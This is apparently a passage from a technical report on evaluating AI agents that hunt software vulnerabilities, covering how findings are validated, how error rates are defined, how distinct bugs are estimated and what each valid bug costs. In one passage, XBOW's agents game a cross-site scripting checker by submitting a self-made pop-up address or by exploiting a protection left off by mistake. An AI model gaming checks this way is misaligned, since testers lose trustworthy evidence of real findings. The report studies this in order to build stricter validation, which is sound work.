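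On 50 alerts from C and C++ code newer than the model's training data, the best agent from the main test removed 21 of 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed one of 28 real flaws. Without tools, the same model removed only 8 false alarms, and it did no better when Xiong and Zhang added the files the agent had opened to its prompt. The agent's advantage therefore came from investigating step by step, not just from seeing more code. DeepSeek Chat didn't benefit in the same way. On the OWASP programs, using SWE-agent led it to change 145 correct dismissals into false alarms, often because it strayed from the original alert and reported a different problem, such as a missing cookie setting.

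### Tests that run the code

Memory errors, such as the use-after-free bugs in ksmbd, are nearly mechanical to check. AddressSanitizer, a tool built into common compilers, adds a check before almost every read and write in a program and keeps a map of which memory the program may use. It leaves forbidden gaps around each block of memory, marks freed blocks as forbidden, and delays their reuse. If the program reads or writes a forbidden address, AddressSanitizer stops it and prints the type of error, where in the code it happened, and where the program allocated and freed the block.

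Without this tool, the same error may have no visible effect, or may crash the program much later in unrelated code. A person can check a finding by running the program with the tool on the supplied input and seeing whether the error recurs. False alarms are rare because the log records an error that occurred while the program was running.

Failure to reproduce a fault is weak evidence that the report is false. AddressSanitizer checks only code that runs, and even there it misses a write that jumps over the forbidden gap between memory blocks into another valid block. It also misses the use of freed memory that the program has already reallocated. To detect CVE-2025-37899 at run time, a tester would need the kernel version of AddressSanitizer and two requests that arrive at just the right moments.

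A crash also does not prove a vulnerability. It may depend on an input that no attacker controls, or on a test program that calls a function in a way the function's documentation forbids. Someone still has to decide whether an attacker could cause the crash in normal use.

Korda and Evron tried to reproduce all 190 of their remaining findings automatically. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote an attack and a small isolated environment to run it in. The attack worked in 144 cases and failed to reproduce the flaw in 13. The other 33 tests were inconclusive, crashed or were blocked. Korda and Evron treat the 144 as a lower bound on the number of correct findings, because flaws that depend on timing or on a complicated installation are hard to reproduce this way. But the model also wrote the script that reported success, and an error in the script, the attack or the environment could make a false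 finding look real.

Many flaws in web applications cause no error. If a shop's website shows one customer another customer's invoice, the server has worked normally, and the result is wrong only because it breaks the shop's rules. No general-purpose detector includes those rules. XBOW, a company that builds AI agents to attack software and find its flaws, tries to supply a test for such flaws. In the 2025 conference talk *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, XBOW researcher Brendan Dolan-Gavitt calls the method deterministic validation. The agent has to provide a particular kind of evidence, and ordinary code with no AI in it checks it.

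One form of evidence is a canary, a long random string that the testers plant where an outsider should not be able to read it, such as in a file on the server or a row in its database. An agent can't guess the string, so an agent that returns it must have got in. Other checks don't require preparing the target. For cross-site scripting, the agent supplies a web address, and the checker opens it in a browser and looks for a particular pop-up on the target's own site. For SQL injection, the agent supplies one request that should make the database wait one second and another that should make it wait five, and the checker sends both and times the replies.

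The agents found ways around the check for cross-site scripting. The checker did not test how the address began, so one agent passed by submitting an address that itself contained the pop-up code, without any flaw in the target. Another agent exploited the absence of a browser protection that XBOW had switched off by mistake. Canaries are harder to cheat, but planting them requires control over the target.

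A checker's designer also has to choose whether to risk accepting false findings or rejecting real ones. An agent could return a server's password file as proof that an attacker can read any file on the server, but Dolan-Gavitt describes an agent that made a quoting mistake and read the password file on its own machine. XBOW could instead require a script that fetches any file the checker specifies. This check is less likely to accept a false finding, but it will reject a real one if the agent fails to write a working script.

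Dolan-Gavitt acknowledges that even canaries don't justify the "zero" in the talk's title. A canary proves that an agent could read something, but the software may allow this on purpose. For example, many programs for home storage servers let their users read every file. Flaws in permissions and business rules are the hardest to test for automatically, so XBOW had a person plant canaries in places such as other users' private profiles. An agent working with such canaries found a way around the access rules of Redmine, a project management system.

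### Experts and maintainers

A human expert can judge things a test program cannot, such as whether an attacker could ever reach the faulty code, but experts can disagree. For the C and C++ alerts in *Sifting the Noise*, two people, each with at least six years of programming experience, independently judged all 50 alerts. They agreed on 43 and settled the other seven by discussion. That much disagreement could lead two honest teams to publish noticeably different error rates for the same findings.

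Expert reviewers also confirm that a bug exists more often than they confirm its claimed severity. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce and assess its models' findings. In May 2026, it reported that reviewers had found 90.6 percent of 1,752 supposedly high- or critical-severity findings to be valid, but had confirmed that severity for only 62.4 percent. "Valid" is a broad term here, because Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) counts a real bug as a true positive even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it.

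Maintainers know what their software promises and which attackers it has to withstand, so their acceptance is the best evidence that a finding is a vulnerability and not just a bug. But their standards differ. The Linux kernel team assigns CVE numbers very freely, while curl has become increasingly strict about what it accepts as a low-severity vulnerability. Some maintainers never answer. Dolan-Gavitt reports that after 90 days XBOW had heard nothing about a file-reading flaw in the mapping program MapProxy.

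Two projects that used the same service within weeks of each other show the effect of these standards. In October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which scans open-source projects that apply and sends the findings privately to their maintainers. One applicant was radare2, a toolkit of more than a million lines of code for taking compiled programs apart. In *Myths in R2Land*, its maintainer, pancake (2026), describes receiving 372 reports with AddressSanitizer crash logs and inputs to reproduce each problem. The maintainer could test every report and spotted no false positives.

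Zero errors in 372 reports is a strong result. If the reports were independent, it would be compatible with a true error rate of at most about 1 percent. The suggested patches were less reliable, since they often treated the symptom and left similar bugs in nearby code. pancake's test established that the bugs were real, but the post doesn't say how many of the 372 problems radare2 would treat as vulnerabilities under a strict definition.

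curl received 45 reports of vulnerabilities from the service on 5 November, also with inputs to reproduce them. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts. They accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not even bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, and its recommended change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

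Of the 45 reports, 40 (89 percent) were wrong to claim a vulnerability, but only four (9 percent) were wrong to claim a bug. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. Curl's higher bar for vulnerabilities may explain part of the gap between the two error rates, but probably not all of it, because ordinary bugs made up 80 percent of this batch, compared with about 43 percent of the vulnerability reports that curl had received from all sources earlier in the year.

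### The false discovery rate and the false-positive rate

Once a checker has sorted the findings, a tester can calculate the false discovery rate, which is the share of findings that are wrong, and the precision, which is the share that are right. In statistics, the false-positive rate is the share of all safe items that a test wrongly flags. It can be much lower than the false discovery rate because safe code is so much more common than vulnerable code.

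Suppose a project has 10,000 functions, 10 of which contain a vulnerability. A model detects 90 percent of the vulnerable functions and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the safe ones.

| | Reported | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Safe functions | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |

The false-positive rate is 1 percent, which sounds excellent. But the model has produced 109 reports, and only 9 are right. The precision is about 8 percent and the false discovery rate about 92 percent. In general, if a share b of the functions is vulnerable, the model detects a share d of those, and it flags a share f of the safe ones, then

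precision = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)).

The share b is the base rate. If it is 1 in 1,000, the model would have to reduce its false alarms from 1 percent of safe functions to 0.09 percent for half of its reports to be right. Dolan-Gavitt uses the same argument to explain why XBOW's agents need strict checks.

Benchmarks can hide this problem because they usually contain a large proportion of vulnerable code. About half of the programs in the OWASP Benchmark are vulnerable. After the best agent in Xiong and Zhang's study had filtered the alerts, about 1,097 real flaws and 83 false alarms would remain, a precision of 93 percent. If an agent with the same error rates examined the 10,000 functions in the example, it would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 630, a precision of just over 1 percent. The true figure could be much better, because real functions may be easier to recognize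 as safe than programs designed to fool scanners, but the benchmark results aren't enough to determine it.

Outside a benchmark, testers usually cannot calculate the classical false-positive rate, because nobody knows which parts of the project are safe. The rate also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. For example, a hundred false alarms are 1 percent of 10,000 functions but a far smaller share of the lines of code. As a partial substitute, testers can run the model on code in which the maintainers have fixed a known flaw. If the fix works, any report that the old flaw is still there is false.

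Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) uses "false-positive rate" to mean the false discovery rate, as is typical. Semgrep, which sells a code scanner, made one pass with each of Claude Code (using Claude Sonnet 4) and Codex (using o4-mini) over 11 open-source Python web applications, asking separately for each of six types of flaw. Its researchers checked all 445 findings by hand and confirmed most of their verdicts on a running copy of the application.

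Semgrep judged 46 of Claude Code's 330 findings (14 percent) and 21 of Codex's 115 (18 percent) to be real. It calls these percentages true-positive rates and the remaining 86 and 82 percent false-positive rates, but the standard terms are precision and false discovery rate. A true-positive rate is the share of all real flaws that the agents found. Semgrep acknowledges that it could not measure what the agents missed, so it could not calculate that rate.

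The gap between 14 and 18 percent is no basis for preferring Codex. If the two had the same precision, a gap this large would still arise by chance about one time in four. The findings also cluster by application, so they are not really independent. Claude Code's best category was insecure direct object references, in which a site fails to check that a user may see the record they ask for. Of its 59 findings in that category, 13 were right. It was right 10 times out of 10 in one application, which apparently supplied most of its successes, and wrong all 7 times in another. When Semgrep ran the same search for these flaws three times on one application, the runs returned 3, 6 and 11 findings.

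Semgrep's precision figures also depended on how the researchers checked the findings. Many reports of missing permission checks looked correct on paper, but precision fell considerably once the researchers tested them. The models are now old, so the percentages describe performance as of mid-2025.

### Correcting for a checker that makes mistakes

People who can't review every finding often let a model do it and report the share it accepted. That share is not the precision, but a tester can estimate the precision from it after measuring the checker's errors. Let t be the true share of correct findings. If the checker accepts a share s of the correct findings and a share e of the wrong ones, the share it accepts overall is

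a = s × t + e × (1 − t), which gives t = (a − e) / (s − e).

Suppose a model accepts 40 percent of a large batch of findings. On a sample that experts had already judged, it accepted 90 percent of the correct findings and 20 percent of the wrong ones. The estimated share of correct findings in the batch is then (0.40 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 29 percent rather than 40. About 64 percent of the accepted findings are correct.

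The estimate becomes unstable when s and e are close together, and its accuracy is limited by the quality of the expert sample. The error rates also have to be measured on the same kind of findings as those being checked. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* recommends measuring them again whenever the model that generates the answers changes, because wrong answers from a stronger model get past a fixed check more often. A checker calibrated on o3's reports might accept too many false findings from a newer model, which writes up its mistakes more convincingly.

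### More runs with an imperfect checker

In the o3 experiment, 28 of the 36 findings on the smaller input were false, and the other eight all described the same bug. If Heelan had made another 100 runs, he could have expected about 28 more false reports and eight more reports of that bug. The false discovery rate would have stayed at 78 percent, while the number of false reports per distinct bug would have doubled from 28 to 56.

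For a bug with a hit rate of 8 percent, 36 runs give a 95 percent chance of finding it at least once and produce about 10 false reports. After that, almost everything new in the output is false, although the second hundred runs could have found a different bug, as the runs on the larger input did. Some of the false reports probably repeat each other, which would reduce reading time, but Heelan does not say how many of the 28 were distinct.

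An automatic checker can remove many of the false reports, but its own errors limit what repetition can achieve. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, analysed the common practice of generating answers until one passes a test. Suppose each run has a probability g of giving a correct answer that passes and a probability w of giving a wrong answer that passes. The first answer to pass is then correct with probability

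g / (g + w),

and the number of runs does not appear in this formula. With more runs, it becomes more likely that some answer passes, but no more likely that the answer is right. If a checker accepted all of o3's correct reports and one in ten of its false ones, g would be 0.08 and w about 0.028, and the first accepted report would be right 74 percent of the time, however many runs the tester was willing to pay for. A checker that sometimes rejects correct reports does less damage, because another run may produce a correct report that passes. The exception is a checker that always rejects a certain kind of flaw, as the agent in *Sifting the Noise* nearly did with weak hashing.

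Stroebl and colleagues let models retry programming problems until a program passed a benchmark's original tests, then used a much larger set of tests to check whether it was correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models were wrong more often than those by stronger models. For some weak models, the programs that passed were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of retries would have let these models match that accuracy.

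They also asked how many attempts are worthwhile when a wrong program that passes does harm. If the harm was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in their main comparison, even if attempts cost nothing. This is because easy problems get solved in the first few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a larger share of passing programs are wrong.

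Their finding that weak models produce more false passes is compatible with the warning in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* about strong ones if a strong model makes fewer mistakes but each one is harder to catch. Suppose a weak model is right 20 percent of the time and 10 percent of its wrong answers pass, while a strong model is right 80 percent of the time and 30 percent of its wrong answers pass. If every correct answer passes, 29 percent of the weak model's passing answers are wrong, compared with 7 percent of the strong model's, even though each of the strong model's mistakes is three times as likely to pass.

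Unlike in these programming problems, a tester searching for bugs can keep every finding that passes instead of stopping at the first. The limit therefore applies to the share of accepted findings that are correct, not to the number of bugs found. Difficulty probably still has a similar effect, though. Early runs find the easy bugs, and later runs mostly find them again while adding new mistakes, so the precision of new findings falls as the search continues.

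### Why the published rates cannot be ranked

Put side by side, the results in this section appear to form a league table.

| Search | Findings | What counted as correct | Who decided | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on ksmbd, 2025 | 36 | a real vulnerability | Heelan, apparently by reading | 78% |
| Claude Code on 11 applications, 2025 | 330 | a real vulnerability | Semgrep's researchers, mostly by testing | 86% |
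| Codex on 11 applications, 2025 | 115 | a real vulnerability | Semgrep's researchers, mostly by testing | 82% |
| Mythos Preview on curl, May 2026 | 5 | a vulnerability under curl's rules | curl's security team | 80% |
| OSS Scanner on curl, November 2026 | 45 | a vulnerability under curl's stricter rules | curl's maintainers | 89% |
| The same 45 reports | 45 | any real bug | curl's maintainers | 9% |
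| OSS Scanner on radare2, 2026 | 372 | a real bug | radare2's maintainer, by testing | 0% |

o3, with no tools and a single prompt, is very unlikely to be more accurate than a scanner from the end of 2026 that sends working test inputs with its findings, even though the table suggests this when taken at face value. Changing only the definition moves the result for curl from 89 to 9 percent.

Reviewers also saw the findings at different stages. Heelan read o3's raw output, while the radare2 reports came from a harness that, by pancake's account, first builds the program with AddressSanitizer, runs it and verifies each problem. The harness may have produced just as many false alarms, but it discarded them before anyone saw them. Its rate of zero is therefore for the whole system, including the filtering, while o3's 78 percent is for a model's unfiltered output.

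The codebases differ just as much. Before Mythos Preview was run on curl, the project had already had years of fuzzing, and other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in less than a year. Few serious flaws remained, and a low base rate raises the false discovery rate even if the model is no worse. radare2 had also been through an AI scan, but it has over five times as much code as curl, and one person maintains most of it as a hobby.

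None of the rates includes missed flaws, so a harness can reach a false discovery rate of zero by reporting one obvious bug and nothing else. Heelan pushed o3 in that direction by telling it to prefer no report over a false one, whereas Semgrep told the agents that several vulnerabilities existed and asked for all of them, which encourages false reports.

Even the two results for curl do not show whether Anthropic's tools became more or less accurate between May and November. The first result covers only five findings. By the second, the maintainers had adopted a stricter standard and fixed many more bugs, and Anthropic had not said which model it was using.

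## Counting distinct bugs across many runs

After a tester checks the findings, many of the valid ones describe the same bugs. In an open-ended search, the tester wants to know how many distinct bugs the runs found in total, how many another run would add, and how many remain. pass@k doesn't measure these because it concerns a single known bug.

### Merging reports by root cause

Two runs that find the same bug seldom describe it in the same words. One report may name the line where a server crashes, while another names the function that should have rejected the input. A common rule is to count two reports as one bug if a single fix would resolve both.

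*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* calls matching reports the hardest part of scaling up the study. The researchers first split any report that bundled several flaws. They then searched their list of bugs for possible matches by file, line, title and description, and a separate step assigned each claim to an existing bug or proposed a new one. Each run got credit for a bug only once. At one stage, 84 groups of reports looked new, but an audit under the one-fix rule found only 27 new bugs among them. The rest repeated bugs already on the list.

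Merging too much hides real bugs. If an application fails to check permissions on ten separate pages, a tester who merges by type of flaw will count one bug where there may be ten. Merging by location can instead count one bug several times, because a faulty function shared by ten pages may produce ten reports. Even the one-fix rule leaves room for judgment. One change might have prevented all three ksmbd flaws, which would make them one bug, but the developers fixed them separately. A published total should therefore come with its merging rule, preferably one the testers chose before they saw the results.

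### Overlap and the accumulation curve

The union of several runs is the set of distinct bugs that at least one of them found. If two runs find 60 bugs each, and 40 of those bugs appear in both runs, the union contains 60 + 60 − 40 = 80 bugs. The Jaccard index measures the overlap as the number of shared bugs divided by the size of the union, here 40/80, or 0.5.

If J is the index, each run found on average (1 + J)/2 of the union, or 75 percent in this example. The index ranged from 0.35 to 0.83 across the 24 configurations in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, so a single run found on average between 68 and 91 percent of what two runs found together. The index can also be low because one run found far fewer bugs than the other, rather than different ones. If one run finds 80 bugs and another finds only 20 of those 80, the index is 0.25.

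With more runs, a tester can plot the number of distinct bugs against the number of runs to get an accumulation curve. The order of the runs is arbitrary, so it is best to average the curve over all possible orders. The average number of distinct bugs after k runs is the sum of the pass@k estimates for all the bugs found.

*The History Is the Detector* reports ten identical model runs that each flagged between 125 and 147 code locations. The second run added 32 new locations and the third added 18. Together, the ten runs flagged 243 distinct locations, only 56 of which appeared in every run. These locations are not confirmed bugs, but it is typical for later runs to add fewer new ones.

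### Why each new bug costs more

The theory comes from fuzzing. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, model a fuzzer as someone drawing coloured balls from an urn and putting them back. Each ball is a test input, and each colour is a bug that the input might reveal. If a single input reveals bug i with probability pᵢ, the expected number of distinct bugs after n inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ],

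where the sum covers every bug in the program. One more input then adds Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ bugs on average. This amount shrinks as n grows, because the easy bugs soon turn up and contribute nothing more.

How quickly the curve flattens depends on the spread of the probabilities. Böhme and Falk argue that they roughly follow a power law, with a few very easy bugs and many rare ones. If a program had ten bugs that each had a 1/2 chance of being found in a run, ten with a 1/4 chance, ten with a 1/8 chance, and so on, going from 10 runs to 20 would find about ten new bugs. The next ten would take 20 more runs, and the ten after that another 40. Finding the same bugs faster is much easier, because twice as many machines find them in half the time.

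They tested this on more than four CPU years of fuzzing across almost three hundred programs. On 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, 512 machines would find in under a minute what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But each additional vulnerability required multiplying the number of machines. They estimated the results for larger fleets by compressing the timings of recorded campaigns rather than running the machines. This assumes that extra machines can share their discoveries without overhead, so finding new bugs probably takes even more machines than they estimated.

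The formula for S(n) applies to language models as long as the runs are identical and independent. The exponential cost is less certain, because it depends on the power law, and Böhme and Falk studied only random fuzzers. The ten runs in *The History Is the Detector* fit an exponential cost surprisingly well. If a typical run flags 136 locations, the middle of the reported range, and every doubling of the runs adds 32, the totals should be 187 after three runs and 242 after ten. The actual totals were about 186 and 243. However, ten runs cover little more than three doublings, and false reports that turn up only once would also keep the total rising.

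A search can also keep finding new bugs at a steady rate if its runs aren't independent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents, all using Claude Mythos Preview, that searched 15 open-source projects together. They shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and learned to specialise. They found 266 vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, with another agent deciding which were valid and new. Agents that can see what others have found can look for different bugs, though the rate might have fallen if the search had gone on for longer.

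### Estimating how many bugs remain

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting how many marked fish appear in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, works on two runs. Let the first run find n₁ bugs and the second n₂, with m in common. If the second run is equally likely to find a bug whether or not the first run found it, then m/n₁ estimates the share of all N bugs that the second run finds, which is n₂/N. The total is therefore about

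N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

If two runs find 60 bugs each and 40 of them are the same, the estimated total is 60 × 60 / 40 = 90. Together the runs found 80 distinct bugs, so about ten remain unseen. The standard error is roughly √(n₁n₂(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m)/m³), or 4.7 here, which gives a 95 percent range of about 81 to 99. The estimate is very unreliable when m, the number of shared bugs, is small.

That range allows only for luck, and differences in how hard bugs are to find usually cause a bigger error. The first run finds mostly easy bugs, which the second run is more likely to find again than the average bug. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. For example, we would expect two runs to find 60 bugs each, with 40 in common, if there were 90 bugs that each had a hit rate of two thirds. We would expect the same counts from 160 bugs if every run found 35 of them and had a 20 percent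 chance of finding each of the other 125. A third run would help distinguish these cases, because it would add about 7 new bugs in the first and 16 in the second.

Three pairs of runs can be compared with a fuller count of vulnerabilities. The first pair, in *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), used a different prompt for each run to look for 105 known vulnerabilities in 19 applications. The second is the two GLM-5.3 runs in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, where all the configurations together found 265 vulnerabilities. The third is a typical pair from the ten runs in *The History Is the Detector*.

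| Pair of runs | Found by each | Shared | Union | Estimated total | Fuller count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two prompts, 19 applications | 93 and 83 | 81 | 95 | 95 | 105 |
| GLM-5.3, one codebase | 127 and 115 | 82 | 160 | 178 | at least 265 |
| Identical runs, flagged locations | about 136 each | 104 | 168 | 178 | at least 243 |

All three estimates are too low. The two prompts found such similar sets of vulnerabilities that the formula gave an estimate of less than one unseen vulnerability, but both prompts had missed the same ten.

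With more than two runs, a tester can use the Chao1 estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao. It takes the number of distinct bugs found, D, the number that exactly one run found, f₁, and the number that exactly two runs found, f₂:

N ≈ D + f₁² / (2f₂).

If many bugs turned up once and few turned up twice, many more probably haven't turned up at all. When a bug is counted at most once per run, ecologists multiply the added term by (t − 1)/t, where t is the number of runs, and call the result Chao2. The correction matters only with few runs. For the two runs of 60 bugs, f₁ and f₂ are both 40, and the corrected formula gives 80 + 10 = 90, the same as capture-recapture.

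Ten runs on the program with 35 easy and 125 hard bugs would find about 147 distinct bugs, 34 of them once and 38 twice. The corrected estimate is then 161, close to the true 160, whereas the estimate from two runs was 90. The easy bugs no longer distort the estimate because they turn up far more than twice. For planning, f₁/t gives a slightly high estimate of how many new bugs one more run would add, here about three.

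Chao1 is still best treated as a lower bound. It is too low when some of the hard bugs are harder to find than others, and no formula can detect a bug that every run misses. For example, Neef and colleagues' models missed a cross-site scripting flaw in all 90 attempts, so an estimate based on those runs could not have included it.

Merging mistakes change these estimates more than they change the union. If a tester fails to match ten of the 40 shared bugs, the union rises from 80 to 90, but the capture-recapture estimate rises from 90 to 120. If the tester wrongly matches ten pairs of different bugs, the union falls to 70 and the estimate to 72. The estimated number of remaining bugs can therefore range from 2 to 30, depending only on the merging. False findings that get past the checker tend to raise the estimate, because most of them appear in only one run.

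### Making the runs differ

Identical runs spend much of their effort finding bugs that earlier runs already found. Copies of a model can behave very similarly even when they have plenty of freedom. In another Anthropic experiment, 30 agents built a game, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. Testers therefore try to vary the runs, but this can make the estimates above less reliable.

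To avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, gave each run a different file. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, and the agents started with the highest-rated files. In *Revelio*, Hou, Wang and colleagues also assigned a separate agent to each file in nine heavily fuzzed projects. They then tried to trigger each suspected flaw, and confirmed 14 security issues by hand. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, instead assigned each agent a different type of attack.

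Small assignments may also help because models tend to stop early. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), models given a file with nine vulnerabilities typically reported only three or four. Those models are old, but newer ones may still stop early to some degree, which would be a reason to run a model more than once on a promising file.

Two runs on different files share almost no bugs, so capture-recapture would produce an enormous total unrelated to how many bugs remain. Comparing two complete sweeps of all the files, with each sweep counted as one run, avoids this problem.

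The two searches being compared must also cover the same code. Anthropic ran independent agents on the same 15 projects as its team of 45, but told them to search only the core directories. They found 21 vulnerabilities, 12 of which were among the team's 266. Using all 266 in the formula gives 21 × 266 / 12, or about 466, but roughly half of the 266 were outside the core directories. Using only the half inside them gives an estimate of about 233 vulnerabilities in the core code, give or take 80. This estimate still assumes that the team and the independent agents, which used the same model, didn't tend to miss the same vulnerabilities.

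Changing the prompt is a milder way to vary the runs. Neef and colleagues found that prompts naming the type of flaw were generally better at finding the known vulnerability, so a series of such prompts may reach bugs that a general one rarely reports. The gain can be small, though. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, the better prompt found 93 of the 105 vulnerabilities, and the other prompt added only two. Changing the harness may not help much either. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), which appears to have used general programming tasks, found that swapping harnesses changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one, and led the model to the same files.

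Mixing models is more promising when they miss different bugs, as they did in the "Silent Failures" study. But a second model may mostly repeat the first one's results. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* reports that, with the same prompt and harness, Claude Opus 5 found 14 vulnerabilities that Sonnet 5 missed, while Sonnet 5 found only two that Opus 5 missed.

A capture-recapture estimate from two runs is too low if the bugs that are easy for one model to find are also easy for the other. If the models have opposite strengths, or if later agents read earlier reports and deliberately look elsewhere, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. These errors can partly cancel out, but a tester can't tell from two runs whether they have.

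A tester who wants both variety and a usable estimate can run the same mix of files, prompts and models in every pass and keep the results of each pass out of the others. The passes are then independent repetitions of one procedure, and Chao1 gives a reasonable lower bound on the number of bugs that procedure could eventually find.

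## Calculating the cost per valid bug

Once a tester has checked the findings and merged the duplicates, the cost per valid bug is a single division:

cost per valid bug = (setup + runs × cost per run + findings × cost of checking each) ÷ distinct valid bugs.

Setup, the first term, covers writing the harness and prompts, getting the target to build, and making trial runs. Someone who uses the same harness on many projects can spread this cost. For example, $4,000 of engineering comes to $40 per project over a hundred projects. The second term covers every run, including those that found nothing, crashed or ran out of time. It also includes the charges for any extra model that ranks files or reviews reports. The third covers the time people spend on every finding, whether true, false or a duplicate.

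Failed runs can account for most of the cost. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent the patches for 100 Linux kernel vulnerabilities and asked it to write programs that trigger the flaws in the unpatched kernel. It tested two models, running each once per vulnerability.

| Model and reasoning setting | Successes | Average successful run | Average failed run | Total spending | Spending per success |
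|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, extra high | 56 | $2.49 | $5.96 | $402 | $7.18 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex, medium | 47 | $2.57 | $6.52 | $466 | $9.91 |

Failed runs cost more than twice as much as successful ones, probably because an agent that isn't making progress keeps trying. Successful runs cost almost the same with both models, so a report that averaged only those runs would hide nearly all of the difference between $7.18 and $9.91.

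### Expected spending up to the first hit

Suppose each run costs c dollars and reports the target bug with probability p. Let E be the expected number of runs up to and including the first hit. The tester always makes one run, and with probability 1 − p it misses and the tester is back at the start. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p, and

expected spending to the first hit = c / p.

At $1 a run and o3's hit rate of 8 percent, finding a valid bug would cost $12.50 on average. The Wilson interval for the hit rate is 4.1 to 15.0 percent, which gives a range of about $7 to $24. The cost of a single search also depends on chance. At the 8 percent rate, just over half of searches would succeed within nine runs, but one in twenty would need more than 36.

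Dividing by an average hit rate is misleading when bugs differ in difficulty, as it was for pass@k. At $1 per run, a bug with a hit rate of 12 percent has an expected cost of $8.33, and one with a hit rate of 4 percent has an expected cost of $25. These average $16.67, but dividing by the average hit rate of 8 percent gives $12.50. A bug with a hit rate of zero has no finite cost. The $7.18 from Pu and colleagues is therefore an average for the bugs their agent could reproduce, not the cost of reproducing any particular one. With repeated runs, the agent reproduced only 64 percent of the bugs, so spending more would probably not have reproduced most of the rest.

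### An estimate for the o3 experiment

On the larger input, Heelan's o3 experiment used about 10 million input tokens (100 runs of about 100,000 tokens each). Willison (2025), in a note dated 10 June 2025, gives o3's price until then as $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the input cost about $100, or $1 a run. If each run produced 10,000 output tokens, including the model's reasoning, the output would have added $40 in total.

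The smaller input, which produced the 36 reports, was 27,000 tokens and cost $0.27 a run. A round figure of $1 a run would also cover about 18,000 output tokens.

Checking the reports probably cost far more. For *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers and code reviewers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, whose conventional code scanner raises many false alarms. Reviewing an alarm there takes about 10 minutes, and a second person reviews every alarm that the first considers false. At two reviews each, 36 reports would take 12 hours. If an expert's time costs $100 an hour, checking accounts for $1,200 of the $1,300 spent to find one distinct bug.

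These figures rest on assumptions, so it is worth seeing which of them matter.

| Assumption changed | Runs | Checking | Total for the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $1,200 | $1,300 |
| Runs cost a fifth as much | $20 | $1,200 | $1,220 |
| Half as many false reports | $100 | $733 | $833 |
| One hour to check each report | $100 | $3,600 | $3,700 |
| Tester stops at the first hit (average) | $12.50 | $150 | $162.50 |

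Making the model five times cheaper reduces the cost per valid bug by 6 percent, while halving the false reports reduces it by 36 percent. The time spent checking each report matters most, and the estimate of 20 minutes may well be too low. The Tencent alarms concerned null pointers, array bounds and division by zero in advertising software. Judging whether two threads can collide in ksmbd is harder, and curl's security team needed hours to check five reports.

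The last row adds the cost of checking to the earlier formula. If a run produces f findings on average and each costs h to check, the expected cost of the first hit is (c + f × h) / p, here (1 + 0.36 × 33.33) / 0.08. This is much lower than the cost of the full search because the tester doesn't pay for the other seven reports of the same bug. A tester can stop at the first hit only when looking for a known bug, because an open-ended search gives no signal to stop. In practice, duplicates are quicker to read than new reports, so the full search would cost somewhat less than $1,300.

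### Reducing the cost of checking

A person has to check an average of 1 ÷ precision findings to get one valid finding, so checking costs h ÷ precision per valid finding, where h is the cost of checking one finding. At o3's precision of 22 percent, that is $150. If eight valid findings describe the same bug, checking costs $1,200 for that bug.

A model can do the first round of checking cheaply. Du and colleagues tested several methods on 433 Tencent alarms, of which 328 were false, and paid between $0.0011 and $0.12 per alarm. One method uses static analysis to find the conditions needed to reach the suspected error, then has a model judge whether those conditions can all hold at once. With Claude Opus 4, this method cost $0.12 per alarm, removed 94 percent of the false alarms and kept 88 percent of the real bugs. The same model with a basic prompt removed only 26 percent of the false alarms.

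If the better method worked equally well on o3's reports, a person would read about nine reports instead of 36, and the total would fall from $1,300 to about $400. That is optimistic for kernel code. The filter might also discard a real bug. It would be unlikely to reject all eight reports of CVE-2025-37778, but CVE-2025-37899 may have appeared in only one report, which the filter would have a 12 percent chance of rejecting. A filter lowers the cost per valid bug only if it cuts total spending by a larger share than it cuts the number of bugs.

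Another option is to rank the findings and check only the most promising. Gross's tool, Raink, has a model rank about ten items at a time, then reshuffles them and repeats until a clear top group emerges. In one test, it sorted about 1,500 functions changed by a firewall update and put the one with the security fix at the top. Gross estimates that ranking about 600 short items costs about ten cents. But a tester who checks only the top of the list doesn't know how many valid bugs are further down, so the number of unchecked findings should be reported alongside the cost per valid bug.

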